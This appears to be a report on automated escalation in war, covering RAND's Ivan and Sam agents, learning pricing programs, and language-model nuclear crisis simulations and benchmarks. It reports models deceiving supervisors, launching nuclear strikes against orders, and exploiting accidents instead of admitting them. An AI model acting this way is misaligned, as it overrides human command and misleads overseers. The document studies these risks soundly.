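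All of these cases are therefore about first shots. They show that such systems do fire at the wrong thing, and that people and other machines nearby may react, but they don't provide a value for the loop gain between enemies. Horowitz and colleagues point out that, over the longer record, accidents have raised tensions between countries many times but have not led to escalation. That is somewhat reassuring, although people had time to decide what to do next in nearly all of those accidents.

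### A circuit breaker between enemies

The E-mini halt worked because the exchange could measure the price directly, had set the limit in advance, and could stop every trader at the same time. Two armies would need something both can measure, such as shots fired in a sector. Their counts would differ, because each side sees its own launches better than the other's and may mistake a glint for a rocket. If one army's count reaches the agreed limit first, that army stops while the other keeps firing.

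If Red only ever answers fire, Blue doesn't need an agreement, because Blue's silence ends the exchange after one more Red volley. But if Red is really attacking, the pause gives it free shots. Let *S* be what Blue saves by pausing if Red is only retaliating, and *D* the extra damage if Red is attacking. Pausing is better if the chance of a real attack is below *S*/(*S* + *D*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing would save Blue 400 drones if Red is only retaliating and lose it 100 more if Red is attacking. Blue should then pause unless it is at least 80 percent sure of an attack. If the extra damage is instead the loss of a port worth as much to Blue as 3,600 drones, the threshold drops to 10 percent.

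Blue can lower *D* by pausing only part of its force's activity. For example, it could stop shooting at launchers and aircraft but keep shooting down incoming missiles. That rule would have prevented the fight between the two patrols at the start of this report, because Blue's first shot was aimed at the supposed source of a launch. It would not have saved the Tornado, which the Patriot battery mistook for an incoming missile.

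Publishing the limit is also riskier in war than in a market. Traders know the exchange's rules, but a trader who sells just before a halt does limited harm. If Red knew Blue's limit, it could keep its attacks slightly below that level, or trip the breaker on purpose and exploit the pause. If Blue kept the limit secret, Red could not tell a pause from a malfunction or a trap, and might not stop in response. Both governments would also have a reason to seize what they could just before a halt, as armies often do before a ceasefire takes effect.

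The pause would have to be much longer than five seconds. The exchange needed only enough time for programs to refill the order book, and an auction then set a price at which trading could restart. Two governments would need time to compare accounts by telephone, perhaps half an hour, with their forces exposed throughout. They would also need a rule for what happens when the pause ends, or the swarms would resume at the same distance with the same software. They could, for example, agree in peacetime that a tripped breaker sends both swarms back a set number of kilometres. Each side could check the withdrawal on its own radar without seeing the other's code.

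## What happened when programs took the place of leaders and commanders?

Even when a drone starts a fight by firing at a glint, in most scenarios a government decides whether to widen it. Researchers have been writing programs to make that decision since the late 1950s. In 1959 the political scientist Oliver Benson tried to turn loose assumptions about how states behave into instructions that a computer could follow. *Reconstruction of Oliver Benson's "Simple Diplomatic Game"*, from the social-science archive ICPSR, covers 25 nations as of 1965. It contains nine measures of each nation's resources, which the program uses to compute war potential, and nine of its aggressiveness. The researcher therefore entered each nation's aggressiveness before the crisis began.

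The defence contractor Raytheon built a computer model of the whole Cold War for the Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency. It was called TEMPER (Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine), and *TEMPER Volume II, The Theory of the Model* (1965), one of seven volumes, explains its theory. The agency then had outsiders check the model. *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations* (Pool, White and colleagues, 1966) assessed how much scientific support each main assumption had and whether the assumption was relevant to managing crises. TEMPER could run without human players, so its results could be no better than those assumptions.

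In Harold Guetzkow's Inter-Nation Simulation, from the same period, people acted as the senior officials of nations while a computer handled part of the simulated world. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, extended it into an all-computer model, SIPER (Simulated International Processer), by replacing the participants with programmed decisions. SIPER kept much of the human game's simulated world, so it was close to a controlled test of what changes when rules replace players. Guetzkow (1987), in *Development and Utilization of Global/World Models in International Affairs*, still expected global models to be very useful in foreign policy, but he called their demands on scholars overwhelming and admitted that they strained their users' patience.

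### RAND's automated war game

RAND tried again on a larger scale in the early 1980s, with a system later called the RAND Strategy Assessment System. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes automated war games in which rule-based programs replace the human teams. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains why. Few specialists were available to play Soviet leaders, and human teams varied in skill. An American team that wanted to practise against a particular kind of Soviet behaviour also needed an opponent that behaved the same way every time.

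Four programs ran the game. The Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and its allies, the Blue Agent for the United States and NATO, and the Green Agent for everyone else. The Force Agent worked out the results of battles and kept track of time in the game. A human team could replace any of them.

In the Red and Blue Agents, a program for the national leadership directed programs for the military commands. The leadership program picked from war plans that analysts had written in advance, since the researchers considered inventing strategies far beyond the artificial intelligence of the time. It also set limits on the chosen plan, such as which commanders could use nuclear weapons. The military programs carried out the plan and adjusted its details. If events contradicted the plan's basic assumptions, for example because the opponent had escalated, the leadership program had to review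 its choice of plan.

The program made each decision in a fixed sequence. First it summarised the state of the simulated war in a few judgements. Front-line positions and casualties determined the status of the ground war, which helped determine the status of the main theatre, which helped determine overall status. Other rules rated the prospects of the current plan and the risk that things would go much worse than expected. The program then revised its assumptions about the opponent, third countries and the course of combat, and projected what would happen if it carried on. Next it chose how far to escalate, what to aim for, and which strategy to use, in that order. The table paraphrases three lines from a simplified set of rules for an American leadership during a conventional war in Europe.

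| Main theatre | Elsewhere | Prospects | Risks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals met | Good | Any | Any | End the war |
| Progress | Good | Good | Low | Continue the conventional war |
| No progress | Bad | Bad | Any | Make a demonstrative nuclear strike |

The last line orders a nuclear strike however high the risks are.

Before carrying out a plan, the program could test it in a smaller simulation inside the main one, which RAND called a look-ahead. The look-ahead used the program's own model of the opponent, which could be wrong. If the plan failed, the program tried the next one on a ranked list, which might include other strategies, then other objectives, then other levels of escalation. If no plan passed, it notified a human operator. For example, a program playing a cautious Soviet leadership whose invasion of Iran had run into American troops might test several plans for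 a quick conventional victory, find that all failed, and settle for partial gains without considering nuclear weapons.

In *Treatment of Escalation in the RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, Glaser and Davis (1983) considered formal decision analysis, in which a program calculates the best option from probabilities and values, as an alternative to written rules. They thought the method might be invaluable for developing and evaluating rules, but expected most of the finished agents to contain little of it.

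### Ivan K and Sam 5

Nobody knew how Soviet or American leaders would behave in such a war, so RAND planned several versions of each, called Ivans and Sams. To create one, an analyst wrote a short essay on the leader's outlook and filled in a checklist of twenty attributes, including appetite for risk, willingness to use nuclear weapons, and the leader's view of the other side, which could be mistaken. The analyst then sketched how the leader expected the war to unfold and marked the most plausible moves on a ladder of 17 situations, from Soviet preparations to invade Iran up to intercontinental nuclear war. After writing down a few guiding principles, the analyst could start on the huge number of if-then rules that a model needed.

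Davis and colleagues worked through two examples, Ivan K and Sam 5, but did not offer them as best estimates. Ivan K is an opportunist that will invade Iran but does not intend to start a war in Europe. Sam 5 uses nuclear weapons to show resolve. If NATO's conventional defence of Europe is failing, it makes a demonstrative nuclear strike on the territory of a Soviet ally. If the Soviets keep going, it makes a larger strike that also hits Soviet territory.

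A run that matched these two sets of rules could easily end in general nuclear war in Europe. One of Ivan K's principles permits escalation out of any level of war that Ivan K rates as unstable or foolish, such as the demonstrative use of tactical nuclear weapons. When Sam 5 fires a warning shot to stop the war, Ivan K can therefore answer with a larger strike if that would help militarily. Its principles also forbid ending a war while Blue is still fighting vigorously, or going back from nuclear to conventional fighting except for tactical reasons.

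An analyst could trace that result to particular lines. RAND designed the system for this, with a programming language that non-programmers could mostly read and a log of the reasons for each decision. Written rules also make mistakes easier to find than in an ordinary strategy paper, where a contradiction might go unnoticed for years. For example, Sam 5's essay rules out strikes on the Soviet homeland unless strategic nuclear weapons have hit Europe or there is warning of an intercontinental attack, but its decision tree includes such strikes in the second demonstration.

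The drawback is that the escalation in the output is mostly what somebody wrote into the rules. Whoever gave Ivan K its principle about foolish levels of war had already decided that a warning shot might fail. An Ivan without that principle might stop escalating, and the simulation cannot show which version is more like the Politburo.

Rules can still combine in ways that their authors did not foresee. Suppose Sam 5's look-ahead uses a model of Ivan that backs down after a demonstration strike. The strike passes the look-ahead test, but Ivan K, the actual opponent, answers with a bigger one. If Sam 5 chooses another plan once the analyst corrects the model, the escalation was caused by a false belief about the opponent. This finding is more useful than the nuclear war itself, because nobody had to write the misunderstanding into either side's rules for escalation.

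### What RAND learned, and why the leaders disappeared

RAND published more about how the agents worked than about what happened when they ran. By April 1986 nobody had used the leadership models in an applied study, although the prototypes worked in demonstrations. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, says that the rigour of modelling can change basic perceptions of escalation and de-escalation, and gives as an example an assessment of flexible response, NATO's policy of matching its response to the level of aggression. The system could also run a political contest without combat, in which two leadership programs reacted to each other's signals. This is the closest RAND came to automated governments responding only to each other, but the 1986 report describes it as a way to operate the software and gives no results.

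Much of the benefit seems to have come from writing the rules. Two analysts who disagree about whether Moscow would use nuclear weapons may find, once they have to specify the situation, that they agree about what Moscow would do and disagree only about how likely the situation is. Reviewers also disagreed about whether the simulated leaders were realistic. One called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leadership the United States would face in a crisis, while others found it very realistic. Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, acknowledges that the field had no recognised experts and no experimental data.

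The prototypes also left out the case closest to inadvertent escalation. Their wars began with a Soviet invasion in Southwest Asia. Davis and colleagues warned that their ladder did not deal well with wars in which both superpowers sent forces to a dispute in the Middle East, because each might then believe it was reacting to the other's aggression. Rules for that situation would have been harder to write, but automated responses seem most dangerous there. The researchers also still had to make the rules more sensitive to the pace of events and add chance to the most critical decisions. Without chance, repeating a run could not show how often a war would escalate.

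The combat part of the system developed into the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, which defence analysts used for many years, while the simulated leaders, the Ivans and Sams, seem to have dropped out of regular use. The most likely reason is the end of the Cold War. After 1991 there was no Soviet leadership to model, and every new opponent would have needed its own essay, checklist and rules. The Pentagon's priorities may also have contributed. Davis and Blumenthal complained in a RAND paper that the Defense Department was working hard on connecting its combat models but showed far too little interest in their substance.

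RAND's practice of comparing many possible leaders, instead of arguing for one, later grew into exploratory modelling, which tests a conclusion across many sets of assumptions. Davis returned to the original idea in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2022), which argues that artificial intelligence should help players and simulated agents understand how an adversary might see a conflict while acting on uncertain and mistaken information. Language models, which can play a leader from a written description, have since made such an adversary much easier to produce.

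### Soldiers with local rules

RAND's agents made decisions from the top down, but in the late 1990s Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American military research centre, started with individual soldiers. His program EINSTein and its predecessor ISAAC don't require a written battle plan. Each soldier occupies a square on a grid and can see, shoot and move only within set distances. Its "personality" is a set of weights that determine how strongly it moves towards or away from friends, enemies, the wounded on each side, and each side's flag.

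At every step, a soldier calculates a penalty for each square within reach and moves to the one with the lowest penalty. In a simplified version, it multiplies the distance from the square to each thing by its weight for that thing, then adds the results. Suppose square P is 3 steps from a friend and 5 from an enemy, while square Q is 1 step from the friend and 7 from the enemy. A soldier with a weight of 1 for friends and 2 for enemies gives P a penalty of 13 and Q a penalty of 15, so it moves to P, nearer the enemy. If its weight for enemies is −1, the penalties are −2 and −6, and it moves to Q. Other rules can reverse a weight during the battle, so that a soldier advances only when it has enough friends nearby.

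Large numbers of these soldiers produce patterns that look like tactics, including frontal assaults, flanking moves and encirclement. The rules don't describe any of these manoeuvres, so their causes are harder to trace than the causes of a decision by Ivan K or Sam 5.

Models of this kind rarely include the decision to escalate. In EINSTein the two sides are enemies from the start, and soldiers shoot at enemies within range. They have no rule for deciding whether the shooting should begin or has gone too far. This suits such models, which usually address how a force should fight once a war has started. A soldier that sees only a few squares also cannot tell when it has crossed a line that matters to a government.

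### The missing model of two automated forces

A simulation of a flash war would need local rules for the drones and sensors at the border, and a rule for each government on when to recall its forces, reinforce them or attack elsewhere. Very few, if any, published agent-based models show two opposing autonomous forces escalating from a border incident. Altmann and Sauer's account of two swarms is a verbal argument. Wilmes and van Waas simulate only an arms race, and EINSTein simulates combat but leaves out politics. The simulated nations of Rivera and colleagues do escalate, but they have no swarms reacting to one another in seconds. Claims that simulations have demonstrated the danger of a flash war therefore rely on related cases, particularly financial ones.

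A very small model gives an idea of what such work could add. Suppose that pairs of opposing patrols are spread along a border, and each pair starts fighting if a neighbouring pair does. If a glint starts one pair fighting, the fighting spreads along the whole border. Now suppose that one pair in ten, chosen at random, has cautious software and joins in only if the pairs on both sides of it are fighting. The fighting then spreads in each direction only until it reaches a cautious pair. On a long border, if the first pair to fight is an ordinary one, it draws in nine more on each side on average, so 19 pairs fight. If two pairs in ten are cautious, the average is four on each side and nine in total.

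These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the patrols being in a line. If each pair reacted to a dozen others, the fighting could spread around the cautious pairs, and making a tenth of them cautious would do little to contain it. A modeller would have to know how far each drone's sensors reach and which drones share data before judging how much caution is enough.

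## How do agents with learned rules behave in simulated crises?

RAND's analysts wrote Ivan K's principles by hand, but an agent can also learn its rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A researcher can then give it a written description of a country and ask it to act as that country's leader.

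### Learning from a reward

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate, *Q*, of what each action is worth in each situation. After every action the program corrects the estimate:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (reward + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*)

The learning rate *α* sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes one at random in case another action is better.

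The learning rate can determine whether a threat works. Suppose the attacker from the deterrence formula, who gains 1 if nobody retaliates and loses 4 otherwise, faces a defender who retaliates 15 percent of the time. That is below the 20 percent threshold, so the attacker gains 0.25 per attack on average. If the attacker is a program that learns from experience and ignores future rewards, its estimate for attacking is close to 1 after a long run of unpunished attacks. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single retaliation drops the estimate to −1.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets for doing nothing, so it stops attacking. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops only to 0.5 and the attacks continue. Three retaliations in a row would be needed to stop them.

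The best rule to learn also depends on the opponent and on *δ*. Against tit-for-tat, with Axelrod's payoffs, a program does best by holding fire if *δ* is above two thirds, alternating strikes with restraint if it is between a quarter and two thirds, and striking every time if it is below a quarter. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites showed in the 1990s that Q-learners can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. They had more trouble cooperating with each other, because each one's opponent kept changing as it learned. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues reported that two ordinary learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up striking almost all the time, while learners that considered how their own moves affected the opponent's learning arrived at tit-for-tat.

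Agents can also learn to attack without being rewarded for it. In a 2017 experiment by Joel Leibo and colleagues, two agents earned points only by collecting apples, but each could fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired much more when apples were scarce and a hit kept the other agent out for longer.

Crisis and deterrence games between reinforcement learners seem to be rare. The best-known similar game is Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War. Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program used a language model to write messages to the other players, but *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* notes that it relied on reinforcement learning for planning.

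### Pricing programs that learned to punish

The two booksellers on Amazon used fixed rules. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment with pricing programs that learned. Two Q-learners sold competing products, and each received only the previous round's prices and its own profit. They couldn't send each other messages, but their prices settled well above the competitive level, and they typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

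To find out what was keeping prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the following rounds. Nobody had written this rule of retaliating and then returning to cooperation, which resembles generous tit-for-tat.

Two later results make this less reassuring as a model for armed forces. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fall close to the competitive level if a program also works out what its other possible prices would have earned, instead of learning only from the price it charged. Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues found that cooperation broke down when programs faced partners they had not trained with. Calvano's programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so an armed force would have to practise against a simulated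 enemy. Any restraint it learned there might break down against a rival that had trained elsewhere.

### One language model playing eight nations

A language model's decision rule stays fixed during a simulated crisis, and the model adapts only because each new prompt includes what has happened so far. After training a model on text, developers usually tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of its answers supply the reward.

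Rivera and colleagues tested five models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. On each of 14 simulated days, each of the eight nations could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and send any number of messages. A separate language model then described the consequences. In the prompts, the researchers told the models that their actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. They ran each of three scenarios ten times per model. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

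Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score in the scenario without an incident rose from about 10 to 26. All the models built up their armed forces, although they could have chosen to disarm. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 used them about once per run in the scenario without an incident.

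The scores can mislead because they add up everything a nation does. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average score of the four RLHF-tuned models in the scenario without an incident, but the highest percentage of violent actions, at 2.6 percent. It took fewer actions, about 250 per run compared with about 760 for GPT-4. Nuclear strikes also add little to the scores, accounting for roughly 0.6 points of GPT-3.5's average of 20.9.

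The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through RLHF. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear strikes, or about 20 per run. It justified one strike with "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers expected a model without tuning to behave erratically, and they don't treat it as representative of products in use. But they warn that users can remove the tuning from a released model fairly easily.

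The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 such models, including some built to reason at length before answering. Some of the 12 deceived their supervisors without being told to, or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and more reasoning did not reduce the risk.

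### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models play the opposing leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states resemble the superpowers of about 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

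Both sides move at the same time. On each turn a model first assesses the situation and then forecasts the opponent's move. It then declares an intention and picks an action, which need not match the declaration. The menu has 30 options. Each has a number that the models never see, since they get only a verbal description:

| Option | Hidden value |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
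| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Several tactical strikes, with a threat of worse | 725 |
| Targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 850 |
| Preparing a strategic strike, with a last warning | 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 |

The side with the higher value gains territory in proportion to the difference. A side wins outright when its territorial lead reaches 5 points. Otherwise, the side ahead when time runs out wins.

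Payne reports how often each model reached each nuclear threshold, as a share of its 14 games:

| Model | 125 or above | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1,000 | 1,000 by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% |

At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 percent of the 21 games, and 850 or higher in 76 percent. Payne describes the first figure as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. But 850 and 950 are threats, and the rules let a state make them before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. This happened three times, so the share of games with a nuclear explosion may be somewhat lower than 95 percent.

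No model chose any of the eight options below zero on the escalation scale, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices. When models de-escalated, they used less force but made no concessions. Nuclear pressure rarely made the opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 actions at level 125 or above. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives a rate of 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

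Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. On the last turn of a winner-take-all contest for mineral rights, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it made a tactical nuclear strike. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne concludes that RLHF may have given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that enough pressure can overcome, though he admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

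All six of GPT-5.2's wins in twelve games came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. The result suggests that deadlines may matter, but the sample is small and the games also differed in other ways.

### Two nuclear wars by accident

Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars came from the simulation's accident mechanism. Any action of 125 or above has a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of causing an accident, depending on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moves the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was accidental.

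In a game about fear of a first strike, GPT-5.2 chose the last warning (950), where any accident leads to strategic war (1,000). In a game about the survival of its regime, it chose several tactical strikes (725), where only an accidental jump of three rungs, the largest possible, leads to strategic war. If jumps of one, two and three rungs are equally likely, the chance of this on a given turn is about 2 to 5 percent. GPT-5.2 described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini was the only model to choose strategic war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game, after a briefing that hesitation meant annihilation.

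Payne makes the role of accidents clear in his main text, but in several footnotes he still writes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. Whether it chose that outcome or reached it by accident affects two of his other conclusions. Accidents raised GPT-5.2's final move in two of its six deadline wins, although it might have won those games anyway.

Payne also presents the regime-survival strike as a deception, in which GPT-5.2 built a reputation for empty threats and then struck. But GPT-5.2 declared 725 and chose 725 on that turn, and the accident created the gap between its declaration and its action. In any case, according to the paper's appendix, a side sees its opponent's declaration only on the following turn, so a false declaration can shape a reputation but can't mislead the opponent about the move it accompanies. Accidents explain little of Claude's record, though. Its actions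 exceeded its declarations in 70 percent of cases between 200 and 500 and 60 percent above that, far more often than accidents occur.

Accidents happened in 86 percent of games. The models could have admitted them in their public statements, but in the passages Payne quotes, they look for an advantage instead. GPT-5.2 wrote after one accident that the opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini planned to use the same impression to consolidate its gains. Payne does not count how often a model admitted an accident. A count would matter for inadvertent escalation, because an explanation that the other side believes is one of the few ways to stop an escalation loop after a mistake.

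### The same question five times

The tournament ran each pairing once in each scenario, so it cannot show how much a model's choices vary by chance. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using nuclear weapons.

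Nuclear threats and nuclear use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nuclear use alone was below 2 percent for every model, and Claude never chose it. Gemini chose both nuclear use (1.9 percent) and no escalation (58 percent) more often than any other model, which a single average would not show.

Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would be about as consistent across five runs. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which makes their word choices partly random. A lower setting would probably raise agreement without changing what a model tends to recommend. For DeepSeek, though, 78 percent of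 the nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones, so a single run is weak evidence of how it tends to answer.

The nuclear share depended more on the country than on the wording. Averaged over all models, it was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. When added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

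Nuclear use appears in under 2 percent of answers on this benchmark but in almost every game in Payne's tournament. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, not individual choices. An average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides, and if each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different settings. A benchmark question ends after one answer, while in a game each side responds to what the other has already done and can lose. The two studies also share only one model, GPT-5.2.

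### Does the setting produce the escalation?

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have let the models learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation lies in his rules and briefings. A concession gives the opponent territory for nothing in return, and no outcome rewards both sides for a settlement. A strategic strike can win the game if only one side launches one. The briefing for the alliance scenario states that backing down will set off a cascade of defections, and the one for regime survival states that "all options must be considered".

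But the outcome also depends on which models are playing. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. A game between Claude and Gemini in the same scenario reached 850 and ended in 16 turns. A menu that encourages escalation therefore seems to bring out differences between models that a gentler one might hide.

The effect of deadlines is similarly hard to isolate. All the deadline scenarios also had other pressures, such as a winner-take-all rule, an expected first strike or the overthrow of the government, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, but says that each model's behaviour was consistent across scenarios. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would test the effect directly.

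The models were also playing characters. The briefing describes Beta's leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it often wrote about unpredictability as a tool. One of his examples, according to its footnote, comes from a game in which Claude played Beta against itself. In another, Gemini describes its style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase from the briefing. At least some of the madman reasoning therefore repeats the briefing's description of the character.

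Payne anticipates the related objection that Cold War cues steered the models. He replies that some historical grounding is useful, that each model kept its distinctive style on both sides, and that the same briefing produced very different behaviour. These are good reasons to think the models differ, but finding out how far the briefing influenced all three would take runs with other briefings. Rivera and colleagues answer the same objection by arguing that a government would also give its model goals and a history, so a bare prompt would be less realistic.

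Wording can change a model's decisions even when the meaning stays the same. Jensen and colleagues cite Shrivastava and co-authors' finding that rewording a military crisis scenario, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The questions in Jensen and colleagues' own benchmark are all in English.

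Jensen and colleagues argue that multiple-choice questions let them change one thing at a time and resemble the short lists that military planners give leaders. To check what their options left out, they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not allow. Across the whole sample, the reviewers could match most of the new proposals to a listed option with conditions attached. Of the 12 that departed from the model's usual answer, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The original options therefore seem to have pushed answers somewhat towards force, although 40 written alternatives are too few to say by how much.

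### Models that change within months

Developers replace models faster than researchers can study them. Payne's paper lists Claude Sonnet 4 as Anthropic's latest Sonnet, although Sonnet 4.5 had come out five months earlier, in September 2025. Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 and limit their findings to the exact versions they used. They also found that a model's behavior in one area did not carry over to another. For example, Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

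Payne concedes that newer versions may behave differently, but he has some evidence that traits persist across generations of a developer's models. In his earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, an older generation showed similar traits. Google's models were ruthless, while OpenAI's were highly cooperative, even when opponents exploited them. In the 2026 tournament, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved this way only when it had no deadline.

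Payne has published his code, and Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios, prompts and answers, so other researchers can repeat both studies on newer models. For Payne's tournament, changing the rules would be more informative than changing the models. If a settlement were worth something to both sides and the models still never made a concession, Payne's explanations would be much harder to dismiss.

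## How much do the results depend on numbers the modellers choose?

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 95 percent of Payne's 21 games, but strategic nuclear war broke out in at most three, or 14 percent. Payne chose the odds of the accidents himself. Without them, and if nothing else had changed, the rate of strategic nuclear war would have been 5 percent.

These figures depend on three kinds of choice. The accident odds are numbers, which a programmer can change in one line. The lack of any reward for a settlement is part of the model's structure, meaning its actors, options and connections. Whether to count any nuclear use or only all-out war is a choice about what to measure. This last kind is the easiest to deal with, because a modeller can report several measures from the same runs.

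A model's structural assumptions often affect its results more than its numbers do, but modellers test them less. Suppose two automated forces trade fire with a loop gain of 1.1, so that a provocation grows about 300-fold in 60 exchanges. Trying other gains changes the growth but keeps the assumption that neither side stops. If there is a 10 percent chance after each exchange that one side withdraws, the fight reaches 60 exchanges less than 0.2 percent of the time, whatever the gain. Similarly, Marsh's estimate of a 19,500-year wait for two overlapping false alarms assumes that satellite and radar alarms are independent, and varying the length of her 27-minute window does not test that assumption. If one false alarm in a hundred came from a computer fault that affected both systems, the wait would be about 100 years.

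### Changing one input at a time

A common test changes one input, keeps the others at their usual values and records how far the result moves. It takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it misses what happens when inputs change together. One example is the branching model of mutual alerts, in which each alert step triggers *m* = *k* exp(−*w*/*y*) further steps on average, and a runaway is possible only if *m* is above 1. The illustrative starting values are *k* = 2, a reaction delay *w* of 20 minutes, and a time *y* of 10 minutes to cancel an alert.

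| Change | *m* | Chance of a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0 |
| *k* doubles | 0.54 | 0 |
| *w* halves | 0.74 | 0 |
| *y* doubles | 0.74 | 0 |
| *w* halves and *y* doubles | 1.21 | 33% |
| *k* doubles and *w* halves | 1.47 | 56% |
| *k* doubles and *y* doubles | 1.47 | 56% |
| All three | 2.43 | 88% |

Any two of the changes together make a runaway possible, so a modeller who changed one input at a time would wrongly report that it was impossible.

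Varying one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as inputs are added. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues picture these combinations as a cube with one dimension per input. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners. With ten inputs, every point the test can reach lies within a sphere that fills a quarter of one percent of the cube. The team reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent failed to explore the combinations properly. Many authors also confused uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, with sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty.

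Changing only one input is still useful if the modeller moves it across a wide range and plots the result. *Sensitivity analysis methodologies for analysing emergence using agent-based models*, a thesis, concludes that this helps to find tipping points in agent-based models, where the standard mathematical tools do not apply. *One size does not fit all* argues that the right method depends on the model's purpose, and that simple methods may be enough for an abstract model. A plot of the branching model against *w* alone would show a tipping point at a delay of 7 minutes, but it would not show that the tipping point moves to 14 minutes if *k* doubles.

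### Sampling all the inputs together

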